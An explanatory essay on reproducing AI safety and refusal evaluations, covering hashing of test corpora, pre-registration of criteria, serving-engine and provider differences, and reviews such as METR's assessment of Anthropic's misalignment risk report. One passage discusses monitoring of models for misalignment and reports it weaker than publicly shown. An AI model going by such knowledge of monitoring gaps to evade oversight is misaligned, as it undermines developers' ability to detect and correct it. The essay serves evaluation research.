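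Content and design are hard to separate in refusal tests. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content, which they want to keep private, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things readers need to see. For a refusal test, disclosing the criteria is clearly better. Banterhearts' two graders barely agreed, so a refusal rate from an undisclosed grader would mean little. Publishing the grader lets a developer train a model to use phrases that score well, but keeping the prompts hidden limits how much that would help.

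AILuminate comes close to a workable compromise. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, along with a public list of hazards and criteria for judging answers. Outsiders can rerun the practice half on any serving stack. If the two halves are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public prompts was probably trained on them. Few tests of rarer dangers have enough prompts to split this way.

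### What a reviewer can learn from private evidence

Companies withhold other useful things besides prompts and weights. In October 2026, the independent evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described METR as questioning the method but affirming the low risk.

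METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Rerunning published prompts could not have shown this, because the monitoring happens inside the company. This finding also counts against the suspicion that privileged access always makes a reviewer more favourable to the company. But METR still reached the same overall conclusion about the risk as Anthropic, and it wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

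METR had been more critical in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. So in at least two cases, a reviewer with special access publicly disagreed with part of the company's argument.

### Relying on the people who have access

Private evidence persuades only people who trust the reviewer. Readers of METR's October review can't check whether the withheld examples really show weak monitoring. METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is a better example. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that the public version omitted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop progress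 from accelerating further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

In the R1 case, by contrast, nostalgebraist didn't need permission to check Jose's work. Under controlled access, the developer usually chooses who gets access. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators rarely get copies of frontier weights unless they have a close relationship with the developer, for example as employees. A reviewer who hopes to be invited again has a reason to soften criticism, though METR's record suggests that some reviewers resist that pressure.

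Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI, which runs private safety leaderboards, also sells training data to model developers. If the training data resembles the test questions, its clients' models will have an advantage that outsiders can't detect. A government institute has less commercial interest in the result, but it faces political pressure.

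Controlled access can also be narrow, and a developer can end it. The double-blind pilot covered one small model and two sets of prompts. Larger models will need many linked enclaves, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. Even then, a developer could refuse to approve an evaluator's code or decline to take part again. People who have already downloaded open weights don't face that risk.

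A correctly executed test can still be a bad test, and better cryptography won't solve that remaining problem. South and colleagues accept that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Anthropic made much the same point about safety tests in a November 2026 post. Ryan reports an example in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, in which a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but fail to direct anyone to help. A zero-knowledge proof could still certify that model's high score.

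Controlled access could still allow something close to an outside rerun. A second evaluator could run the same secret prompts in a new enclave with its own grader, and any disagreement would be visible without either evaluator publishing the prompts. The pilot didn't try this, since AVERI and Singapore's institute used different prompts. The second evaluator would also need to confirm that it had received exactly the same corpus as the first, which it could do with a matching hash.

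## What a matching hash of the test prompts proves

Two evaluators who hold copies of the same secret corpus can check that the copies match without showing the prompts to anyone else. Each runs a hash function on their own file, and they compare the results. For a public corpus, the original evaluators publish the hash in their paper, and an outsider checks the downloaded copy against it before running the prompts.

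The usual choice is SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 characters using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. The calculation uses no secret or random input, so the same bytes always give the same number. Two files with the same hash are, for all practical purposes, identical down to the last byte, and any difference between the hashes proves that the files differ. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang), the US government document that defines SHA-256, gives the purpose of the hash as detecting whether a message has changed since someone computed it.

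If an outsider gets a different refusal rate, a matching hash rules out the possibility that the two groups ran different selections of prompts from the same dataset. This holds only if the original group hashed its selection and not the whole dataset.

### Why a match is hard to fake

There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash. Comparing hashes still works because nobody can find such files. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists the properties an approved function should have, and comparing two copies of a corpus by hash relies on two of them.

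Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash. Without it, dishonest authors could prepare an easy prompt set and a hard one with the same hash, run the easy one and publish the hard one. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly create a different file with the same hash as an existing one. This stops an outsider from running other prompts while appearing to use the originals.

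NIST measures these properties in bits, where a strength of *n* bits means that an attacker needs about 2^*n* attempts. SHA-256 has a strength of 128 bits against collisions, so a machine that tried a billion billion files a second would need about ten trillion years to find a collision. Finding a second file that matches the hash of an existing file is harder, with a strength of 256 − log₂(*L*/512) bits for an existing file of *L* bits. For a 10,000-byte file of prompts, the strength is about 249 bits.

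Older hash functions are weaker. NIST rates the collision resistance of SHA-1 at less than 80 bits, and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, has traditionally identified each version with a SHA-1 hash. A Git identifier still protects well against mistakes, but SHA-256 is safer if somebody might be cheating.

### Prompts that read the same but hash differently

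A file that contains only the word "hello" has a SHA-256 hash beginning 2cf24dba. Pressing Enter after the word adds one byte, and the hash then begins 5891b5b5. The rest of the hash changes too, so nobody could tell from the two hashes that the files are almost the same.

Prompt files can easily change like this by accident. Windows programs traditionally end each line with two bytes, while Linux and macOS programs use one, so converting a file of 100 prompts, one per line, adds or removes 100 bytes. Many datasets use the JSON format, in which `{"id": 7, "prompt": "..."}` and `{"prompt": "...", "id": 7}` are the same record with the fields in a different order. Someone who opens a dataset in one program and saves it from another can reorder the fields in every record without noticing.

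In both cases the model will normally receive the same text, so a mismatched hash doesn't show that two groups ran different prompts. But a script that expects one-byte line endings may leave an invisible character at the end of every prompt in a Windows file, and the model would then receive that character too.

The simplest precaution is to publish the file itself and hash it before any program re-saves it. If software has to regenerate the file, everyone needs to use the same rules for writing it. PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), a proposed format for recording what an evaluation has to achieve, includes such rules. According to Falsify's *Playground*, a web page for trying out the format, a PRML file uses UTF-8 text encoding, one style of line ending, field names in sorted order and a single line break at the end.

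Even rules like these can be too loose. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, by PRML's developer, describes how a version that worked in Python gave different hashes in other languages. The JavaScript version put invisible spaces after some values. The Go version wrote the fields in a random order. Python wrote one millionth as 1.0e-06, Rust as 0.000001 and JavaScript as 1e-6. The developer had to add a rule for each case before all four programs agreed. A corpus of prompts contains few decimals, but its text can cause other problems, such as the two ways UTF-8 allows of storing "é", which look identical on screen.

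Most evaluations involve several files, and one hash of the whole bundle shows only whether anything differs. A list of the files with a hash beside each, often called a manifest, also shows which file differs. Researchers can hash the list too and print that single value in their paper, since a change to any file changes its line and therefore the hash of the list. With a separate hash for each prompt, an outsider could find that prompts 31 and 77 differ and the other 98 match.

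### What a matching corpus leaves open

A matching hash shows only that the outsider and the authors have the same file of test prompts. If the outsider's run gets a refusal rate of 60% where the authors reported 90%, the difference could still come from whether the authors' script sent the whole file to the model, which weights they used, which chat template wrapped the prompts or how the grader labelled the replies. The authors can publish further hashes to narrow down the cause.

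| Hash of | What a match shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus file | Both sides have the same prompts | Which of them each side ran |
| Weight files | Both sides have the same stored weights | Whether the engine loaded them, and at what precision |
| Final token numbers | Template, system prompt and special tokens agree | What the engine did with the tokens |
| Grader's code and prompt | Both sides used the same instructions for labelling | Which version of a grading model followed them |
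| Authors' raw answers | The answers haven't changed since the authors published the hash | Whether the model wrote them |

A large model's weights usually come in several files, so they need a manifest too. Their hashes will match only if both sides use the same format. Banterhearts' GGUF and Hugging Face files, for example, would have had different hashes even if someone had converted one from the other without losing precision. An engine can also load the right file and then quantize the weights in memory, which a hash of the file wouldn't reveal.

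An outsider can probably learn the most from a hash of the final token numbers. The hash would change if the template or system prompt were different, or if the engine added an extra start token, as Ollama does. It would also change daily with Llama 3.2, whose template inserts the current date. The numbers have to come from the engine itself, because running the tokenizer separately would miss anything the engine adds. They also need a fixed format, as the prompts do.

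Hashing the grader is easy when it is a list of phrases and a short script. If the grader is a model, a matching hash of its instructions can't show whether the model itself changed between the two runs, as GPT-4o may have in the R1 case. If the authors publish the tested model's raw answers, outsiders can grade the answers from both runs with the same grader on the same day.

A hash of the raw answers serves a different purpose from the others, which is to let people detect any change made to the answers after the hash is published. It usually can't confirm a reproduction, because an outsider's answers from another serving stack will rarely match the originals byte for byte. When the answers are too dangerous to print, vetted reviewers can receive them privately and use the hash to confirm that they have the originals.

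All five hashes could match even if the result was invented. Dishonest authors could hash the real prompts, weights and tokens, then write 100 refusals by hand and hash those too. Another hash wouldn't expose this, because a hash identifies data but doesn't show how someone produced it. A witness is needed to confirm that the answers came from those inputs.

If a model's weights are open, an outsider can check that it was run on the test prompts by running it again. If both sides use a deterministic setup, or the outsider emulates the original chip's arithmetic, the hash of the new answers should exactly match the published hash of the original answers. The original evaluators could hardly have produced that hash without running the model on those prompts. For a closed model, outsiders have to rely on someone who watched the run, a secure enclave or a cryptographic proof of execution.

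A provider could also vouch for each answer by signing it. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, for signatures that tie every output to a model version and deployment configuration. The signature would prove that the provider claimed to use that version and configuration, so a customer could hold the provider to the claim later. But a provider willing to misstate which model it was serving could also sign the false claim, and the provider may well be the developer of the model under test.

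### What evaluation tools record automatically

Few evaluators will compute all these hashes by hand, so most will rely on what their software saves. Inspect, the testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log for every run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the log's contents. Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness (lm-evaluation-harness) differ in several ways that matter for a rerun.

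| | Inspect | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Dataset name, location and sample identifiers, plus the text of each sample | Every prompt and answer, by default when called from Python |
| Test code | Git commit, with a flag for uncommitted changes | Git commit |
| Model | Name, arguments and generation settings | Name, arguments and generation settings, with more detail where available |
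| Chat template | No separate entry | The template, if the evaluator applied one |
| Software | Package versions | Environment and tokenizer details |
| Grader | Scorers and their arguments | Set by the task |

Inspect flags uncommitted changes, which warns outsiders that the commit in the log may not match the code that ran. This mismatch occurs if, for example, a researcher edits the grader and runs the test without committing the edit to Git.

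Inspect has no corresponding safeguard for the corpus. Its dataset entry doesn't include a hash of the contents, so if somebody rewords a prompt but keeps its identifier, the entry stays the same. An outsider can still compare the text of every prompt, but needs the full log to do so, not just the summary at the top.

By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. An evaluator can turn on full logging, but a request to a chat service normally contains the messages before the server applies the template, so the final tokens remain unknown. Inspect also saves the request identifiers that several providers issue, which could help confirm that a particular request took place if the provider keeps its own records.

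People can edit an Inspect score after the run, for instance to correct a grading bug. The editing function keeps the old score along with the editor's name and reason, but the log is an ordinary file, so someone could change it without using the function. Publishing a hash of the log as soon as the run ends would make later edits detectable.

lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points* shows a riskier default, in which the harness applies no chat template unless the evaluator asks for one. When it applies none, it prints a warning if the model's arguments contain "inst" or "chat", as they would for most models with "Instruct" in the name. The name of the chat-trained Gemma 3 4B ends in "it", so an evaluator who forgot the template would get no warning, though the results file would show that no template was applied.

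An evaluator can also tell the harness to run only certain prompts. The harness saves any limit on the number of prompts but not a list of individually chosen ones, so an outsider would have to use the saved answers to work out which prompts were run. Another setting, which the harness does save, makes it reuse stored answers from an earlier run, so a "repeat" may not run the model at all. The result files can also include hashes of the chat template, the system prompt and each task's samples, which would let two people compare most of their setup in a few seconds.

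The example file in Hugging Face's *Saving and reading results* shows that Lighteval, the company's testing tool, hashes each task's examples and full prompts separately. If two runs have matching example hashes but different prompt hashes, the prompts must have been formatted differently. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* says the tool also records the numerical format of the weights and, where available, the exact version of the model on Hugging Face's site. That version normally covers the template file as well as the weights.

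These records work best when the test program and the model run on the same computer. If the model runs on a separate server, the package versions in the log describe the evaluator's machine. The log omits the server's engine and driver, which are more likely to affect the answers, unless the evaluator adds them. Inspect has a free-form metadata field where the evaluator can record them.

### Fixing the criteria before the run

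A log also can't show what the evaluators intended to count as a good result. Falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, an add-on for Inspect, addresses this by having evaluators hash their criteria before the test. PRML is an attempt to bring pre-registration to AI evaluation. Medical researchers have long registered their trial plans in advance so that they can't quietly change the question after seeing the results.

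A PRML file has nine fields. The right-hand column shows how an evaluator might fill them in for an invented refusal test.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Format version | prml/0.1 |
| Claim identifier | A unique code |
| Time of creation | 1 December 2026, 09:00 |
| Metric | Refusal rate |
| Comparator | At least |
| Threshold | 0.90 |
| Dataset | The corpus's name and SHA-256 hash |
| Seed | 314159 |
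| Producer | The organisation making the claim |

Falsify, the software for PRML, writes these fields in the fixed format and computes the SHA-256 hash. An independent timestamp authority can sign the hash with the current time. The evaluator can also enter the hash in Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. After the test, anyone with the file can recompute the hash and check the timestamp offline. In Falsify's demonstration, a score of 0.934 passes a threshold of 0.85. When someone lowers the threshold to 0.80 after locking the file, the start of the hash changes from 9cb2a71b to 77559d46, and the software reports tampering even though 0.934 passes both thresholds.

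The timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain time, but as Falsify acknowledges, it doesn't show that the test came afterwards. An evaluator could run the test on Monday, get 91%, register a threshold of 90% on Tuesday and announce a pass on Wednesday, and the timestamp would still be valid. It is much more convincing if the evaluator couldn't have run the test before registering the threshold, for example because the developer hadn't yet released the model.

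An evaluator could also register several tests and publish only the ones that went well. PRML's developer admits in the article on the four programming languages that the file format can't prevent this. One suggested remedy is to have an outside registrar number the claims in sequence, so that a missing number would reveal a withheld result.

None of the nine fields identifies the weights, the serving stack or the grader. According to the Inspect add-on's description, the hash also protects the model version. Falsify can attach a hash of the model in a separate statement, but the link between that hash and the run is incomplete. In a funding application on Manifund, a site where people propose projects to donors, the developer calls this the main remaining technical gap. The dataset hash also needs checking. The article's sample file contains the SHA-256 hash of an empty file (beginning e3b0c442).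 This is presumably a placeholder, but an evaluator could still lock and timestamp the sample file with it in place.

The developer makes a reasonable case that evaluators seldom fix their criteria in a way that outsiders can check. A government testing programme in Singapore asks participants to publish the thresholds they used to interpret their results. The developer read all 29 of the programme's published case studies and could work out the rule separating good results from bad in only three. The developer is promoting a remedy and so has an interest in finding the problem, but has published a document-by-document record so that others can dispute the count.

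It's less clear that people need this tool. An assurance firm told the developer that the firm's own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which the developer called the best objection so far. Many refusal studies report a rate without a pass mark, so they have no threshold that someone could change later. For those studies, the more useful part of a PRML file would be the dataset hash, which would make it harder to drop awkward prompts after seeing the answers.

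Hardly anyone uses PRML yet. The developer publicly registered a prediction that the project would attract at least three outside contributors within 14 days, but it attracted none. Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, a second funding application, requests money for an outsider to try to break the system. It concedes that the four programs, though they agree, are all one person's work. An evaluator who wants only the basic benefit can get it without PRML by writing the plan in a text file, hashing the file and having an independent service timestamp the hash.

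### Publishing hashed answers

Hashes can also hide the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing the questions in plain text and the correct answers only as hashes. A tester hashes the model's answer and looks for a match. People who already know the answer can confirm it, while everyone else, in theory, learns very little.

Several experts write the questions and send an auditor their hashed answers. The auditor passes each question to the other experts, who answer it independently and return hashes of their answers. If enough of them answered and their hashes agree, the auditor keeps the question. The auditor can therefore check the quality of the test without reading any answers.

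The answers have to match exactly, because a correct answer with different punctuation has an unrelated hash. Bricman suggests asking for answers such as the standard name of a chemical. The need for an exact match rules out refusal tests, since a model can refuse in thousands of ways. Even a suitable question could produce different hashes on two serving stacks if one led the model to add a full stop, so testers would need a rule for standardising the answers before hashing them.

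For a hash to hide the answers, they also have to be hard to guess. Nobody can reverse SHA-256, but anyone can hash a list of candidate answers and see which one matches. If the answer is yes or no, that takes at most two attempts. NIST's definition of preimage resistance, the property that stops people from working back from a hash to its input, covers randomly chosen hash values, not the hashes of likely answers.

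In Bricman's scheme, the experts combine each answer with its question before hashing (salting), so an attacker can't prepare one table of hashed chemical names and use it on every question. As a second defence, the experts use a deliberately slow hash function instead of a fast one like SHA-256. With Bricman's suggested settings, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. At that speed, trying 10,000 chemicals would take a week on one core, or 100 minutes on 100 cores. An honest tester would need about 17 hours on one core to check a model's answers to 1,000 questions.

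These defences increase the computation needed to guess an answer, but an attacker can reduce it by asking a fairly weak language model for its 100 most likely answers and trying those first. Bricman accepts this, and argues that a model whose guesses include the right answer already had some of the knowledge. The scheme also doesn't stop a developer from lying about its model's score.

The same weakness affects anyone who publishes a separate hash for each item in a secret corpus. An outsider could hash every line of AdvBench and see which ones the evaluator had used. They could also identify stock refusals from hashes of individual answers. A single hash of a long file of original prompts is much safer, because an outsider would have to guess every byte of the file correctly.

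An evaluator who wants to hash short secrets can first append a long random number to each one and keep the numbers private. Hashmarks can't do this because its testers must be able to compute the hashes themselves. But two evaluators who share a secret corpus can share the random numbers too. They could then publish a hash for every prompt, and later reveal a disputed prompt and its number to prove that the prompt was in the corpus when they published the hashes.

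## Whether differing scores come from settings or from arithmetic

Suppose two groups have checked by hash that they hold the same prompts and weights, but the second still gets a refusal rate ten percentage points lower. If a setting caused the difference, such as a penalty that one engine applies by default, a fuller report would let the second group copy it, and the gap should close. If rounding caused it, the second group could copy every setting and still get different answers. The two groups would then have to tolerate some disagreement or bear the expense of making their arithmetic identical.

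Pape and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate the effects of settings from those of arithmetic. They ran the same models on several engines, measured how much the scores differed, and then changed the engines' features one at a time to find which ones were responsible. Most of their tests covered mathematics, science, factual knowledge and programming, but they also ran a smaller test of jailbreaks.

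### Five engines on one chip

The engines were vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and LMDeploy, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. Everything ran on a single NVIDIA H100 with 16-bit weights and greedy decoding. The engines handled one request at a time, so other requests couldn't affect the rounding. Pape and colleagues applied the chat template before passing a prompt to an engine, so no engine could substitute its own. They repeated each test with twelve random seeds.

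The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst scores among the six programs. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA (facts) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
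| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The largest gap, 16.6 points, belongs to R1 Distill, a small Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. It got 78.47% of the GSM8K problems right under transformers and 61.87% under Ollama. On the same problems, none of the three Qwen3 models varied by more than 0.4 points. The engines round differently whichever model they run, so rounding would be an odd explanation for a gap that appears in only two models. (It isn't impossible, because the Qwen3 models got more than 90% right and may have had fewer close calls.)

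Individual answers changed more often than the scores suggest. R1 Distill's final answer under Ollama differed from the reference on 27.4% of the GSM8K problems, or more than 360 of them. Since the score fell by only 16.6 points, the remaining changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. R1 Distill's GPQA answers were also over 9,000 tokens shorter on average under Ollama.

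The five models ranked in the same order as under transformers in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was GPQA under LMDeploy, where R1 Distill finished ahead of Qwen3 4B by one question.

Repeating a run on the same engine did not reveal these differences. In most cases all twelve repeats produced exactly the same score. An evaluator using Ollama would have got 61.87% every time and might have reported the figure as very precise. Pape and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the variation between repeats separately from the variation between engines.

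### Where the largest gaps came from

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues tested three of the models, changing one engine feature at a time. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the two models with large gaps.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | R1 Distill, GSM8K | R1 Distill, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Ollama's extra start token | +8.3 | +4.6 | +7.4 | +2.0 |
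| Remove LMDeploy's extra start token | | | +4.7 | 0 |
| Turn off Ollama's repetition penalty | +1.7 | +2.0 | +11.7 | +1.5 |
| Turn off prompt caching in Ollama | −1.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Turn off prompt caching in vLLM | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Make LMDeploy break ties as transformers does | −0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | −3.5 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs in vLLM | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −1.5 |

The clearest case is the second start token that LMDeploy added to R1 Distill's prompts. With it, the model scored 73.54% on GSM8K. Without it, the model scored 78.24%, the same as under llama.cpp and SGLang and within a quarter of a point of the reference.

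Ollama had two such faults, an extra start token and a default repetition penalty of 1.1. A model solving a mathematics problem has to repeat the same numbers and words, so the penalty could easily damage its reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains from the two corrections add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly Ollama's 9.9-point deficit against the reference. For R1 Distill, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap. Neither fault affected Qwen3 4B, whose template uses no start token and whose score did not change when the penalty was turned off.

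The features in the other rows affect scores by changing how numbers are rounded. Prompt caching stores an engine's calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of addition. CUDA graphs, which let the GPU launch a recorded sequence of operations together, also shifted some scores slightly.

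Tie-breaking matters because a 16-bit format can give two tokens exactly the same score. The reference then always takes the token with the lower number. LMDeploy searches for the best token on many cores at once, and timing determines which of the tied tokens it picks. This is a small exception to Horace He's account, in which running a model normally involves nothing that depends on timing.

Settings and arithmetic aren't entirely separate, since an evaluator can switch prompt caching off but its effect comes from rounding. The direction of the effects is more informative. In every case, removing the start token or the penalty raised the score or left it unchanged. Changes that acted through rounding raised some scores and lowered others, and Pape and colleagues found none that consistently did one or the other.

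### What remained after the settings were aligned

Pape and colleagues report the effect of each correction separately, but not a full set of scores with every default corrected. Readers can still estimate what rounding contributes by leaving out the engines with known faults. On GSM8K, R1 Distill scored between 78.24% and 78.47% on the four remaining engines, a difference of three questions. Without Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B's scores differed by at most 0.7 points. On GPQA, where each question is worth half a point, R1 Distill's scores on the same four engines differed by up to 2.5 points.

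A repeat on another chip supports the same conclusion. Pape and colleagues ran GSM8K again on NVIDIA L40 GPUs with Llama 3.1 8B and R1 Distill, and the gaps between engines grew slightly, to 11.5 and 17.2 points. But each engine's score changed by less than one point between the two chips. Changing the chip alters the rounding throughout a computation, so if rounding had caused the large gaps, the new chip should have rearranged them.

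The gaps also persisted when Pape and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. Sampling should average out most of the chance differences that rounding causes when tokens are nearly tied, but not a penalty that lowers the same probabilities in every run. Another check used four requests per batch and left out Ollama and llama.cpp. Llama 3.1 8B's scores varied by only 0.2 points in that check, while R1 Distill still scored about 4.5 points lower under LMDeploy than under the best engines.

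The large gaps in this study came mainly from settings, and better reporting would have prevented them. The remaining differences, caused by rounding, were small partly because GSM8K is a large test. Arithmetic alone had a much larger effect on the 30-problem competition that Yuan and colleagues used, so scores on a short safety test could also shift by several points even when evaluators match every setting.

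R1 Distill is also the model whose attack success rate varied by 8.9 points between engines. That result is harder to explain because Pape and colleagues didn't repeat the one-at-a-time changes on JailbreakBench, the public set of harmful requests they used to measure it. The start token and the repetition penalty are the obvious candidates, since R1 Distill was sensitive to both in mathematics. Some of the spread could also come from the grader, GPT-4o mini, labelling similar answers differently.

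Rerunning JailbreakBench with the penalty off and a single start token would take little compute. If the spread shrank to a point or two, evaluators could deal with it by also reporting these two settings. If most of the spread remained, a developer would have to report the model's attack success rate as a range.

### How often a reader can identify the engine

Better reporting would be an easy remedy if papers already named their software. Pape and colleagues used a language model to survey papers from 2023 to 2025. They divide the 9,018 papers that used open-weight models as follows.

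| What the paper provides | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a file specifying the software environment | 3,860 | 43% |
| Code without such a file | 1,778 | 20% |
| No usable code, but the text names the engine | 1,000 | 11% |
| A link that the survey did not inspect | 663 | 7% |
| Neither usable code nor a named engine | 1,717 | 19% |

At best, somewhat more than half of the papers give a reader a good chance of identifying the engine. Some papers in the second row may name the engine in the text, which could raise that total. But an environment file often lists a package without its version, so some papers in the first row belong in a lower row. The word "usable" is needed because 460 of the linked GitHub repositories had disappeared or contained no code.

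Pape and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand at each stage of the survey and agreed with the language model on 88% to 96% of them. The weakest stage was deciding which papers belonged in the survey, so the total of 9,018 is less certain than the proportions.

Naming the engine also isn't enough, because readers can't tell from the name which defaults, such as Ollama's repetition penalty, were in effect.

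### One model, fifteen providers

An evaluator who rents a model can't switch off prompt caching or remove a start token to test the effect. So the evidence comes from comparing providers, and it also suggests that differing scores come mostly from settings.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an early comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and the companies that host them. In August 2025 the firm ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through each provider 32 times on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025. Six providers had a median score of 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure had 80% and CompactifAI had 36.7%.

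CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's problem was a setting. A Microsoft employee confirmed that the service had been using an old version of vLLM that ran every request at medium reasoning effort, even when the customer had asked for high. Microsoft updated the software, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began running this comparison regularly as the Endpoint Accuracy Index. According to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the firm runs the official weights on its own hardware, following the developer's recommendations, and reports each provider's results as a percentage of the results from that run. The index averages three tests covering tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. The table compares two of the index's snapshots for gpt-oss-120b with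 the corrected results from 2025.

| Provider | AIME 2025 median, August 2025 | Index, August 2026 | Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 80.0% | 101% | 104% |
| Nebius | 93.3% | 97% | 102% |
| Microsoft Azure | 93.3% | 93% | 97% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 87% | 92% |
| Groq | 93.3% | 86% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | | 81% |
| Google Vertex | 83.3% | 72% | 78% |
| Cloudflare | | 70% | |

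The August figures come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* and the November ones from its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which covers 15 providers. Amazon had the lowest score in the corrected 2025 results and now has the highest, while Together AI has dropped from the top group to second from last. The tests are different, so the columns don't measure the same ability. Still, an evaluator who relied on the 2025 results to choose a provider a year later could have chosen badly.

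Between August and November 2026, the score rose for 11 of the 12 providers scored in both months. So many companies are unlikely to have improved at once. Artificial Analysis revised the index in November, which may account for much of the rise.

Artificial Analysis attributes low scores mainly to settings and software faults. Some providers cut answers off before the model has finished reasoning, and others produce far less reasoning at the same requested level. The lowest-scoring endpoints for gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 wrote only about half as many tokens as the reference. Other providers handle tool calls badly. On the tool-use test, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. An endpoint with only that fault would get about 86% on the index.

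Most endpoints for a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, were statistically indistinguishable from the reference, so large gaps between providers aren't inevitable. Epoch AI found that providers serve newly released models noticeably worse than established ones, because early bugs take time to fix. Safety evaluators often want to test a model as soon as it comes out, when a hosted copy is least likely to be working properly.

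A high index score is good evidence that a provider hasn't made a gross error, but the index doesn't test refusals, so an evaluator would have to check those separately.

### Requests that go through a router

Routers are popular partly because they save money. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) estimated that routing requests for one Qwen model was 37.8% cheaper than sending them to its official service. The estimate doesn't account for any difference in answer quality, and the team works for a company that collects data on hosted models and routes requests between them.

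Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, asked eight open-weight models to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They set the temperature to zero and repeated each classification 100 times through OpenRouter, which sent the requests to 33 providers. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences received the same label every time. When the team ran the task on its own hardware, every repeat gave the same result.

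The 26% figure makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because a single different label in 100 attempts makes a sentence count as inconsistent. If a model gave an unusual label 1% of the time, only about 37% of sentences would get the same label all 100 times. But a safety evaluator who ran each prompt once would still not know whether the label they got was the usual one.

Evaluators normally try to solve this problem by pinning the provider, which means telling the router to use only one company. This would have had a limited effect for five of the eight models, because most of their variation arose within individual providers. Possible causes are changing batch sizes on a busy server and a provider running several differently configured copies of a model under one name. Rounding is a bigger problem for customers of hosted models than for people who run their own, because customers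 can't control the batch.

An outsider can get some idea of the cause from which way the answers changed. *Cherry-pick Override*, for example, compared two routes to gpt-oss-120b on a task where the model judged whether a body of evidence supported a claim, opposed it or conflicted. Between the two routes, 28 cases changed from a one-sided verdict to "conflicting", and only 5 changed in the opposite direction. If random rounding were the only difference, the two kinds of change should be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons. A difference in settings or precision is more likely, though nobody has identified it.

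In the summer of 2026, a forum post warned that safety researchers were using OpenRouter without realising how much its providers differ. Around half of the researchers the author had spoken to didn't know this. The post also stated that 31 of 32 research codebases used OpenRouter unsafely, but an AI model had produced that count and the author had only spot-checked it.

A reader who agreed with the warning sharply criticized the figure because the supposed safety codebases included MathArena, a mathematics benchmark. An accompanying AI-written audit had also marked Anthropic down for not guaranteeing that a dated model name always refers to the same weights, although Anthropic states in its documentation that it doesn't change them. The author revised the post and the reader withdrew a downvote, but the figure is still too unreliable to show how common the problem is.

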